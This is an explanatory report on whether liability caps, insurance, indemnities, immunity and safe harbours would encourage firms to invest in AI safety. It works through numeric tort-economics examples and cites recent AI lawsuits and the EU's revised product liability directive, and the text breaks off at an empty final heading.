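# Liability protection, insurance and indemnities as conditions for private investment in AI safety

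## What legal protection is being asked for, and by whom?

Some firms, insurers and lawmakers argue that private investors will not fund artificial intelligence (AI) safety unless the law limits what they can lose in court. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company that trains or uses AI may be liable when its system gives a user dangerous advice or breaks into somebody else's computers. Investment in AI safety funds work that makes such harm less likely or less severe: testing models before release, building safeguards, monitoring models in use, and researching how to control AI systems.

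### The claim in exact form

The argument is that some safety investment would benefit society more than it costs, but that nobody will make it unless the law limits the investor's legal exposure or shifts it to someone else. Legal exposure here means the damages, settlements and lawyers' fees the investor can expect to pay.

A firm invests in a safety measure if *B* is greater than *C* + *L*, where *B* is what the firm earns or saves from the measure, leaving lawsuits aside, *C* is the measure's cost, and *L* is the change it makes to the firm's expected legal bill. The argument for legal protection concerns cases where *B* is greater than *C* but smaller than *C* + *L*. Suppose a start-up could build a monitoring tool for $4 million, earn $6 million from selling it, and expect $3 million in claims over accidents that the tool failed to stop. It would lose $1 million, so it wouldn't build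 the tool, even if the tool would prevent $20 million of harm. A legal limit that cut the expected claims to $1 million would turn the loss into a $1 million profit, but victims would bear the other $2 million.

Legal protection can bring in safety money only if the safeguard creates more legal exposure than it removes, which makes *L* positive. A safeguard that prevents accidents also prevents lawsuits, so *L* is negative and the threat of court is a reason to buy it. Lawfare, a US site on law and security, has published the argument that the prospect of judgments and costly settlements can push developers of the most capable AI models towards better safety practices.

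Whether it does depends on where the money goes. *L* is almost always positive for investment in the risky activity itself, such as building a reactor or using an AI system in a bank, because nobody can sue a firm over an activity it stayed out of. Spending on a firm's own precautions, such as testing, safeguards and incident reporting, usually lowers its legal bill, although a test report might raise it if a plaintiff's lawyer can later use the report in court. Investing in safety products and services to sell to others, such as monitoring tools and audits, exposes the seller to legal claims it would not otherwise face.

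Economists of accident law make much the same distinction between activity and precaution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) illustrates it with driving, where the number of miles is the activity level and how cautiously one drives each mile is the care level. (Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in how this debate comes out.) Legal protection could easily increase activity without increasing care. So if a limit on liability got reactors built, that is evidence about its effect on activity, but not about whether the reactors' owners then spent more or less on precautions.

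People in this debate switch between the two all the time. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mainly argues that for many American businesses, an activity without insurance is in effect forbidden. The paper expects insurance to improve safety, because insurers can demand good risk management as a condition of cover, but the danger in its title is slower adoption, which is about the activity. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes nearly the opposite prediction about the same activity, justifying wider liability for software partly on the ground that it would encourage AI adoption.

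Firms can also underinvest in safety for reasons unrelated to fear of lawsuits, so "unless" may be too strong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have little incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind a faster rival. When nobody can trace a harm, the problem is too little liability, which a legal shield would not fix.

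Companies can also have reason to invest in AI safety without legal protection. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for safer AI, and the provider invests in safety because it can then charge higher fees. The analysis is theoretical and assumes identical customer firms, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. But it suggests that protecting customers from liability would weaken their demand for safer AI, to the extent that their safety-related costs are legal costs.

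### One accident under different rules

The requested protections take several legal forms, which the table compares using one example. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to handle repeat prescriptions. A developer trained the model behind the agent, and a small supplier sold the chain a monitoring tool meant to catch bad orders. The agent doubles the doses of several thousand patients, the monitoring tool misses the error, and the harm comes to $100 million. From the insurance row down, the table assumes that a court would otherwise make the developer pay the full $100 million.

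| Arrangement | Meaning | Who bears the $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care | Whichever firm was careless; the patients, if none was |
| Strict liability | A defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care | The developer, if the rule applies to developers |
| Product liability | A maker pays for harm from a defective product | The developer or the tool's supplier, if the patients prove a defect |
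| Insurance | An insurer takes on a risk for a fee, up to a limit | With cover of $25 million above the first $5 million: the insurer $25 million, the developer $75 million |
| Indemnity | One party promises to pay another's losses or legal claims | The pharmacy chain, if it gave the developer such a promise |
| Liability cap | The law sets a maximum on what a defendant must pay | With a cap of $30 million: the developer $30 million, the patients $70 million |
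| Immunity | The defendant cannot be liable for this class of harm | The patients |
| Safe harbour | Protection only for those who meet stated conditions | With full protection: the patients, if the developer met the conditions; otherwise the developer |
| Backstop | The state commits to paying losses above what private insurance or industry can cover | With a threshold of $30 million: private parties $30 million, taxpayers $70 million |

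The harm is the same size in every row. Patients bear part or all of it under caps and immunities, while someone else pays under insurance, indemnities and backstops. Real schemes mix these protections. The US Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, for example, combines insurance, a cap and a government role.

Negligence is a less strict standard than it sounds. In a car crash case, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, and leaves wider questions aside. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the company used well-established safety techniques. They would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful he was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the classic examples of dynamite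 blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Product liability falls between the two, and how strict it is varies by country. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, and in the US the test for a defective design often comes close to asking whether the maker was careless.

The $5 million that the developer pays before its insurance starts is its retention. If the policy has an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from the cover, the developer must also pay the insurer's $25 million share. A rule of exclusive liability would send every claim to one named party, say the developer, so the patients could not claim against the small supplier. If the developer has only $40 million in assets, the patients go without the other $60 million, even under strict liability with no cap. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and bankruptcy already works as a kind of cap without any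 legislation.

### Who wants protection, and from what

Developers worry about open-ended legal claims for what other people do with their models. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight new complaints against the company by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, most of them from one week in October 2026. In an earlier case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI blamed Raine's misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI has also backed an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if developers meet conditions that include publishing safety reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026).

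Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI systems, makes a narrower request. Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight, and those that did would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse. Unlike plain immunity, this safe harbour would require some safety work in return.

Deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, fear that they will have to pay for its mistakes. The law firm Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's new contract terms in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, makes the same complaint about the leading developers in general. One argument for this arrangement is that the customer decides how to use a tool and knows who could come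 to harm. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools, made this argument in the consultation for *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A trade association told NTIA that insurance companies had owned AI that could analyse images of car crashes for years, but had been afraid to use it because of possible liability.

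Outside evaluators, meaning researchers and auditors who test other people's systems, face legal claims over the testing itself and over any fault they miss, so their requests for protection are fairly directly about safety work. Only a small minority of those who wrote to NTIA discussed safe harbours. A number of them wanted one for researchers, and perhaps for some auditors, who evaluate AI systems in good faith. Some doubted that AI companies should get one for harm from their own systems. Anthropic warned in its comment that making developers solely responsible for all harm could hinder progress in AI, which is not the same as safety.

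Suppliers of safety tools face the same problem as the start-up in the example above. When a court judges whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" is defective, the European directive requires it to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. European lawmakers gave small software firms some relief. A larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree by contract not to recover its losses from that firm. An injured person can still sue either the manufacturer or the small firm.

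Insurers fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also can't see which models their customers run or how well the customers control them. CSIS cites a press report that state insurance regulators approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. These exclusions leave customers more exposed, which is one reason CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop.

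Many of these parties ask for clarity rather than less liability. Google DeepMind wanted policymakers to clarify who is responsible for misuse. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with shareholders, said uncertainty put investors at risk. But a clear rule can also be harsh. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for the companies that train the most capable models, which would settle who pays about as clearly as immunity would. Anyone who cites legal uncertainty as a reason for a cap on liability still has to explain why a clear rule alone wouldn't be enough.

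### The law in December 2026

American courts have not settled whether a developer is liable for what users, or autonomous agents, do with its model. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its maker has to be. This matters more because President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

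Basic questions about liability remain open, including whether a chatbot is a product. Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company asked the federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was asking for dismissal again, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). If ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs cannot use product liability and have to rely on negligence or some other ground.

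The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers reach through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a more ambitious AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in national law on harm from AI, but it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). That leaves the revised directive and national law.

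Under these rules, the patients in the pharmacy example would have to prove a defect, their injury and the link between them. If they showed that their claim was plausible, the court could order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. The developer could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence. This could be a large gap for AI, because developers often can't explain why a model did what it did. The pharmacy chain could not claim compensation, because only natural persons can. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination on their own.

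Under Article 15 of the directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability under the directive to an injured person, and the lawmakers' explanatory text specifically mentions financial ceilings. Within the directive's scope, a member state therefore can't offer AI developers the cap or immunity that some American proposals contain. Companies can still buy insurance and indemnify each other, since neither arrangement reduces what the victim can claim.

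The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products. Member states have to write the new rules into national law by the same date, and most were late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that were under way and 13 that reported no significant progress. That count missed Germany, which published its new law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive binds states, so an injured person generally can't enforce it against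 a private company until it has been written into national law.

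## Why might the risk of being sued make a firm invest less in safety?

In the usual economic model of accident law, the threat of lawsuits makes firms spend more on safety. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes a firm that chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), and an accident causes harm *h*. If the firm must pay for all the harm, its expected costs are *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and it chooses the level of care that minimizes this sum. Society bears the same total cost, so the firm's cheapest choice is also best for society.

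Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm. Its probability is 10 per cent if the firm spends nothing on care, 5 per cent if it spends $2 million and 4 per cent if it spends $4 million. The total cost of care and expected harm is $10 million, $7 million and $8 million respectively, so a firm that must pay for the harm spends $2 million. A firm with no liability spends nothing, because the victims bear the loss.

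A negligence rule can lead to the same result. If courts demand $2 million of care, a firm that spends it owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that spends nothing can expect to pay $10 million. But courts can only demand care they can observe and judge. Shavell's 2008 version of *Liability for Accidents* mentions research and development as something a negligence standard may miss. A firm could do everything a court would check and still spend too little on safety research. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court only needs to know how much harm the firm caused.

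The model assumes that firms are rational, well informed and able to pay, and that courts work properly. Trout lists reasons why real firms fall short of this, including overconfidence, pressure from competitors and the hope of a government bailout. These make liability less effective than the model predicts, but not counterproductive. Liability discourages a safety measure only if the measure adds more to the firm's legal costs than it removes. That can't happen in the model, because *h* stays the same whatever the firm learns about the danger, and nobody can sue over the care itself. In practice it can happen in at least four ways.

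### Test records as evidence

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, in a stage called discovery. A report showing that a firm knew about a flaw may help a plaintiff win. It may also persuade the jury to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are awarded on top of the victim's compensation.

Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw is there and the firm hasn't tested for it, the firm can expect to pay $50 million in damages, equal to the harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and a free repair would then halve the harm. But the test record would triple the damages for the remaining harm.

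| Choice | Test | Expected damages | Firm's total cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | 10% of $50m = $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Test and repair | $1m | 10% of $75m = $7.5m | $8.5m | $3.5m |
| Test and repair, with no record that a court can use | $1m | 10% of $25m = $2.5m | $3.5m | $3.5m |

The firm saves $3.5 million by not testing, although testing would leave society $1.5 million better off. The firm would test if the record multiplied damages by less than 1.6 instead of tripling them.

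Some evidence suggests that jurors punish firms for having studied a danger. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge a car accident case. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, and Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and design costs. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, did not find the experiment's result surprising, because there had been an outcry when the public learned that Ford had compared costs and benefits and decided against an $11 safety alteration to its Pinto car.

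But these companies studied a danger and then did nothing about it, which is also the behavior Viscusi finds that juries punish. The firm in the example repairs the flaw, and a jury might well treat it more leniently. The evidence shows that a record can raise damages, but it doesn't support anything close to a tripling for a firm that acts on what it finds.

Lawyers still warn companies about what they write down. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote legal advice about an engineer who creates evidence for a later lawsuit by emailing his supervisor about a design problem. They argue that developers of dangerous technology will tend to suppress such records unless the law requires developers to keep them and opens the records to outside scrutiny.

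The most detailed evidence on how firms respond comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the investigators who work out how a break-in happened. Lawyers increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. After a court ruling against the bank Capital One, the share of one lawyer's cases with a written report fell from about three-quarters to a quarter or less. Another lawyer didn't want investigators to put nine recommendations in writing, in case the client followed only three and then suffered a break-in that one of the other six would have stopped.

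This can reduce safety spending. The investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff struggle to get money from senior managers without a written recommendation. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the client's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up.

Fear of lawsuits seems to have done less harm to testing before a break-in. Some lawyers had assessments toned down, and one told a testing team to leave a terrible report in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought that this fear deterred testing more in theory than in practice, because preventing a break-in was worth much more than avoiding a bad document. A minority of the lawyers did worry about this effect.

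The last row of the table may explain the difference. A firm that tests, repairs the flaw and writes very little down pays only $3.5 million, less than if it hadn't tested. It still takes some risk, since the plaintiff's lawyers can question its engineers under oath, and other people lose the chance to learn from the test. Trout and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect firms to bury findings about AI accidents for the same financial reason, and want governments to change liability and discovery rules so that firms don't profit from doing so. Trout's employer would benefit from better accident data.

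### What the law already does about records

A firm can't always avoid liability by choosing not to test. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article about responsibility for harm from AI, cites an American rule that treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. The rule alone wouldn't change the decision in the example, because the firm there already expects to pay for all the harm if it doesn't test.

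Punitive damages could lead the firm to test. American courts can award them for reckless indifference to a danger, which may include deliberately choosing not to find out about it. If a court tripled the damages for deliberate ignorance, not testing would cost the firm $15 million instead of $5 million. The firm would test if it thought the chance of that penalty was above 35 per cent. But a plaintiff would need evidence that the ignorance was deliberate, and there would be little if the firm had never discussed the test.

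Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Both fit an investigation after an accident better than a routine test before one. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that courts rarely protect cybersecurity work done before a break-in, so privilege is weakest for the tests that could prevent harm.

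Privilege can also hinder safety work. To preserve it, lawyers hire the investigators, limit who sees the findings and sometimes pass on only their own summary. Investigators complained that technical advice got garbled when lawyers relayed it. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigation records whether or not a lawyer is involved, but requiring firms to disclose specific evidence about the break-in in return.

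Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a firm makes a product safer after an accident, the victim can't use the change to prove negligence or a defect. Without this rule, a firm might leave a dangerous product unchanged until the trial was over. A court may still admit evidence of the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the firm denies it.

The rule only applies to changes made after the plaintiff's own injury, so it wouldn't help the firm in the example, which tested and repaired its product before anyone was hurt. Similarly, if this year's car gained a safety feature before someone was hurt in last year's model, that person can show the jury the new car. The rule also doesn't generally exclude investigation reports, because courts tend to distinguish studying a problem from fixing it.

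That gap matters to manufacturers. In *Getting Evidence of Industry Practice Admitted in Product Liability Litigation*, a paper for a meeting of defence lawyers, Brundage (2020) complains that companies that introduce a life-saving feature get sued for not introducing it earlier. A company could respond by delaying the feature. But once one manufacturer shows that a feature works, competitors that don't copy it risk similar lawsuits, so the threat of being sued could raise or lower the whole industry's safety spending.

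### Losses far above a supplier's profit

A supplier of a small part or tool may risk losing far more in a lawsuit than it could earn from the sale, as suppliers of raw materials for medical implants complained in the 1990s. Suppose a supplier makes $1 million a year from a product and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of facing a $2 billion judgment. If it has enough assets to pay the judgment, its expected loss is $2 million a year, so it will stop selling the product. If it has only $20 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year and it will keep selling the product.

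With these numbers, any supplier worth less than $1 billion would stay. The remaining firms are the least able to compensate victims, and Shavell points out that firms unable to pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to be careful.

A supplier leaving the market isn't necessarily bad. If a product causes $2 million of harm a year and is worth only $1 million to the supplier and its customers together, society is better off without it. The argument for liability protection is stronger when the product is a safeguard that prevents more harm than it causes, or when the supplier has to pay for harm that others caused. Shavell gives the example of a polluting firm in an area with many cancer cases. If a court made the firm pay for all of them, including cases it didn't cause, it might have to close even though its production was worth having.

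Something similar can happen to suppliers. In some American states, a plaintiff can collect a whole judgment from any one of several responsible defendants, so a rich supplier with a small part in an accident may pay for nearly all of it. Even a supplier that wins has to pay its lawyers. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs of lawsuits come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

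The rich supplier could raise its price instead of leaving. It would need another $1 million a year to break even, and customers might pay that if they valued the product enough. But its poorer rival only has to cover $20,000, so it can undercut the rich supplier. Customers may also be unwilling to pay the higher price for a safety tool that mainly protects strangers.

*Torts v. Technology* (2016) makes the more general counterargument that American law lets innovative firms avoid potentially ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about. That would help a supplier whose product turned out to be dangerous in a way unknown to science, but not with a failure that the supplier already expects about once in a thousand years.

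### Tests that break the law

Some safety tests are illegal even if nobody gets hurt. A researcher who probes another company's system for weaknesses without permission may violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. Other tests might involve breaking a contract, copying protected material or handling something that is illegal to possess. The model of care leaves out this kind of liability because it arises from the test itself.

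In the earlier example, if the test record did not increase damages, testing would cost the firm $3.5 million and not testing would cost it $5 million. But if the test added more than $1.5 million in expected fines and claims, the firm would not run it.

Permission solves much of this problem, because a company can test its own products and authorise outsiders to test them too. The risk therefore falls mainly on independent testers, since a company may refuse them permission if it expects embarrassing results. Casper and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI developers to document any safe-harbour policies they have for independent testers.

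A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't bind prosecutors or anyone else whose rights the test affects, and its permission doesn't help when the law bans the material itself. A cap on accident damages wouldn't help these testers either. They would need an exemption from the law that makes their work illegal.

### New methods and industry custom

Courts often judge a firm's care by comparing it with industry practice. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this makes it legally risky to adopt a better practice. They imagine a doctor who invents a way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries from car accidents. The usual treatment injures 5 per cent of patients and the new one 2 per cent, at the same cost.

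The new method would reduce injuries from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients. But doctors who use the old treatment may owe nothing to their 50 injured patients, because they did what doctors normally do, while doctors who use the new one may have to compensate all 20 of theirs. Evidence rules can make this worse. When Parchomovsky and Stein wrote, courts in many states excluded expert testimony that fell outside the scientific consensus, so a defendant might not have been able to explain to the jury why the new method was safer.

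Parchomovsky and Stein think some inventors would develop a safer method, expecting no liability during development, but never sell it. Others would stick to small improvements on accepted methods. They propose that courts either weigh costs and benefits without favouring custom, or give innovations the same status as customary methods. They accept that plenty of innovation happens under the present rules, and their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much safety investment is lost.

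But custom doesn't settle most cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court decided that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. Under that approach, a firm that keeps using an inferior customary method also risks liability. Departing from custom usually counts as evidence of carelessness, but a defendant can answer it by showing that the new method is safer. Parchomovsky and Stein's example is a doctor, and courts give custom more weight in medicine than elsewhere.

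Their argument also applies mainly to new methods that replace old ones. A firm that adds a monitoring tool to its usual precautions is still following custom. If courts do judge AI developers by whether they used well-established techniques, as the Institute for Law & AI expects, a developer would face a greater risk of liability for replacing one of those techniques with something better than for adding a new one.

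### When nobody knows the standard

Firms often can't tell in advance how much care a court will demand. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care or too much. A careless firm might escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But extra care also improves a firm's chance of paying no damages, so the firm may spend more on care than the reduction in harm is worth.

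The table uses the earlier example of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, for which the best level of care costs $2 million. It compares two courts. One is much less likely to blame a careful firm than a careless one, while the other is erratic and its decisions depend only slightly on care.

| Spending on care | Probability of accident | Chance of liability after an accident, responsive court | Firm's expected cost | Chance of liability after an accident, erratic court | Firm's expected cost |
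|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 100% | $10m | 30% | $3m |
| $2m | 5% | 60% | $5m | 25% | $3.25m |
| $4m | 4% | 10% | $4.4m | 20% | $4.8m |

Facing the responsive court, the firm spends $4 million, twice the best amount. Facing the erratic court, it spends nothing.

Under Calfee and Craswell's general condition, a firm at the best level of care will want to take slightly more risk if (1 − *F*)*H*′ is greater than *F*′*H*. Here *H* is the expected harm, *F* is the chance that a court would find the firm's care inadequate, and *H*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which each rises as the firm takes more risk. The left side is the part of the extra harm that the firm doesn't expect to pay for, and the right side is the cost of being more likely to pay for all the harm. Firms may take too much care even if courts are just as likely to set the standard too low as too high.

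This makes it harder to choose the right level of damages. If firms that cause harm have to pay only a quarter of the time, damages under Shavell's formula would be four times the harm, so that firms expect to pay the full amount on average. Calfee and Craswell find that this is too high when firms already take extra care because the legal standard is uncertain. The right multiplier may even be below one, making damages smaller than the harm. But lower damages would work by making firms spend less on care, whereas people who favour legal protection say it will bring more money into safety.

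Firms can have good reason to dislike legal uncertainty even when it makes them more careful. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that more uncertainty harms firms when the authorities are more likely to act against worse violations. So a company that complains the law is unclear may well be right that this hurts it, but its complaint isn't evidence that it spends too little on safety.

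## How do caps, indemnities and immunity change what a firm spends on care?

Most safety measures also prevent lawsuits, so legal protection usually makes them less valuable to the firm that pays for them. The size of this effect depends on the form of the protection, and protection with the right condition attached can even make a firm spend more on safety.

### One safety programme under different rules

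Suppose an AI developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A $20 million safety programme would lower the chance to 0.5 per cent, cutting the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. The programme's expected benefit to society is therefore $30 million more than it costs.

The table shows whether the developer would pay for it. The developer has $3 billion in assets, except in the first row, where it has enough to pay for all the harm. It is strictly liable and cares only about its average costs.

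| Rule | Firm's expected cost without the programme | Firm's expected cost with the programme | What the firm does | Expected harm left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment | $100m | $20m + $50m = $70m | Runs the programme | None |
| Payment limited by $3bn in assets | $30m | $20m + $15m = $35m | Declines | $70m, to victims |
| Liability cap of $3bn | $30m | $20m + $15m = $35m | Declines | $70m, to victims |
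| Free indemnity from the state | $0 | $20m | Declines | $100m, to taxpayers |
| Immunity | $0 | $20m | Declines | $100m, to victims |
| Immunity if the firm runs the programme | $30m | $20m | Runs the programme | $50m, to victims |
| Immunity if the firm publishes a $1m report | $1m | $21m | Publishes the report only | $100m, to victims |
| Compulsory indemnity, priced by risk | $100m | $20m + $50m = $70m | Runs the programme | None, because the fee covers it |

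If a firm faces a 1% chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion in harm, and it must pay for all of that harm, spending $20 million to halve the chance cuts its expected losses by $50 million. A firm with only $3 billion can't lose more than that, so the same spending cuts its expected losses by only $15 million, and it declines.

The $3 billion cap makes no difference to this firm, because the firm could not pay more than that anyway. But it would change the decision of a firm with more than $4 billion at stake, because the programme pays for itself only above that amount (0.5 per cent of $4 billion is $20 million). A $5 billion cap would leave the programme in place, though it could stop the firm from spending more on safety. If another $20 million would cut the chance of an accident from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, it would prevent $30 million of expected harm but save the firm only $15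 million in expected liability.

Immunity and a free indemnity both make the programme worth nothing to the firm. If the indemnity had a retention, so that the firm paid the first $1 billion of any loss, the programme would be worth $5 million to it, which is still much too little.

Immunity is also too broad a remedy for a firm that avoids safety work because a plaintiff could use its test records. It would remove that risk, but also the rich firm's $50 million incentive to prevent the accident. A rule that kept only the test records out of court would preserve that incentive.

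### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that judgment-proof firms may build things that nobody should build, as well as take too little care. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Something similar could happen in the AI example. If the developer's system is worth $50 million before accident costs, the developer profits by $20 million after its expected legal bill of $30 million, but society loses $50 million because the expected harm is $100 million. Even with the safety programme, society would lose $20 million.

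Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance. Without the programme, full cover at a fair price would cost $100 million, of which $70 million would pay for losses the firm would never have to bear. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about average costs won't buy any cover. A more cautious firm will buy it only if its assets are above a certain level.

Limited assets can also make care slightly cheaper for a firm. Victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, so a firm that may go bankrupt doesn't bear the full cost of that spending. In the example, the saving is only $100,000, or 0.5 per cent of $20 million, and it shrinks as accidents become rarer. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents that found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care.

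Whether this applies to an AI developer depends on its finances and the size of the accident. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could have paid. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have needed to raise more money from investors just after a disaster.

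Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main reason to expect too little care from the largest developers. But harm could exceed the $20 billion limit on insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) considers disasters so large that hardly anyone could be held accountable afterwards. Even the richest developers would be judgment-proof in such a disaster.

A firm's owners may also have more to lose than its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also lose their future profits in bankruptcy. If the $3 billion developer expected future profits worth another $2 billion, it would have $5 billion at stake. The programme would then be worth $25 million to it, enough to justify the cost.

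But a firm that is short of money may worry more about running out than about a rare accident. If spending $20 million on safety raised the chance of commercial failure by half a percentage point, the owners would lose another $10 million in expected future profits. They would decline the programme because it would cost them $30 million in total. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, since they lose a lot of money and need to grow quickly to keep their investors.

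Firms may also expect the government to rescue them. A rich firm that would otherwise pay for everything would stop running the programme if it thought the chance of a full rescue was above 60 per cent, because it would then have less than $4 billion at stake on average. The government might rescue a firm without a bailout, by paying for emergency services, compensating victims or giving the firm generous loans and contracts.

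It is unclear how likely governments are to rescue AI firms. Trout argues that governments increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security, which makes a rescue more likely. However, Trout's quick look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that such help was quite limited, although the companies relied on the government's emergency response. An AI disaster could instead lead to a regulatory crackdown, and a firm that expects a crackdown has more reason to be careful.

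### Protection with conditions

The $3 billion firm declines the safety programme without immunity, but runs it if immunity depends on it. The firm then spends $20 million and owes nothing, rather than the $30 million it would expect to pay if it did nothing. Victims can't sue, but their expected uncompensated losses fall from $70 million to $50 million. But if an accident happens, they receive nothing instead of sharing the firm's $3 billion.

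If the condition is a $1 million report, the firm publishes the report and skips the programme, which would now cost it $20 million and save it nothing. The expected harm returns to $100 million, and victims have also lost their claim on the firm's assets. The same happens if the law requires the programme but inspectors can't tell it from a cheap imitation.

The condition can't be too expensive either. The firm will spend at most $30 million to qualify, because that is its whole expected legal bill. A $35 million programme would still be worth having, since it prevents $50 million of harm, but the firm would choose to stay liable.

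Other protections lower this limit. If lawmakers had already capped liability at $1 billion, the firm's expected bill would be only $10 million, and it would no longer spend $20 million to escape liability. The hope of a government rescue has the same effect. So lawmakers who want to trade protection for safety work should be careful about granting protection elsewhere without requiring anything in return.

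Negligence already works much like conditional immunity, since a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the programme as reasonable care, the firm would run it if its assets were above $2 billion, rather than the $4 billion needed under strict liability. Shavell finds that limited assets generally reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability.

A safe harbour is most useful when courts would set the standard of care badly. It can specify in advance what the firm must do to be protected, and require safety research that a court might never examine. But if the required programme turns out to be the wrong one, the firm has no legal reason to do anything better. Under strict liability, a firm with enough assets to pay damages would still gain from finding a better method.

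### Charging for the indemnity

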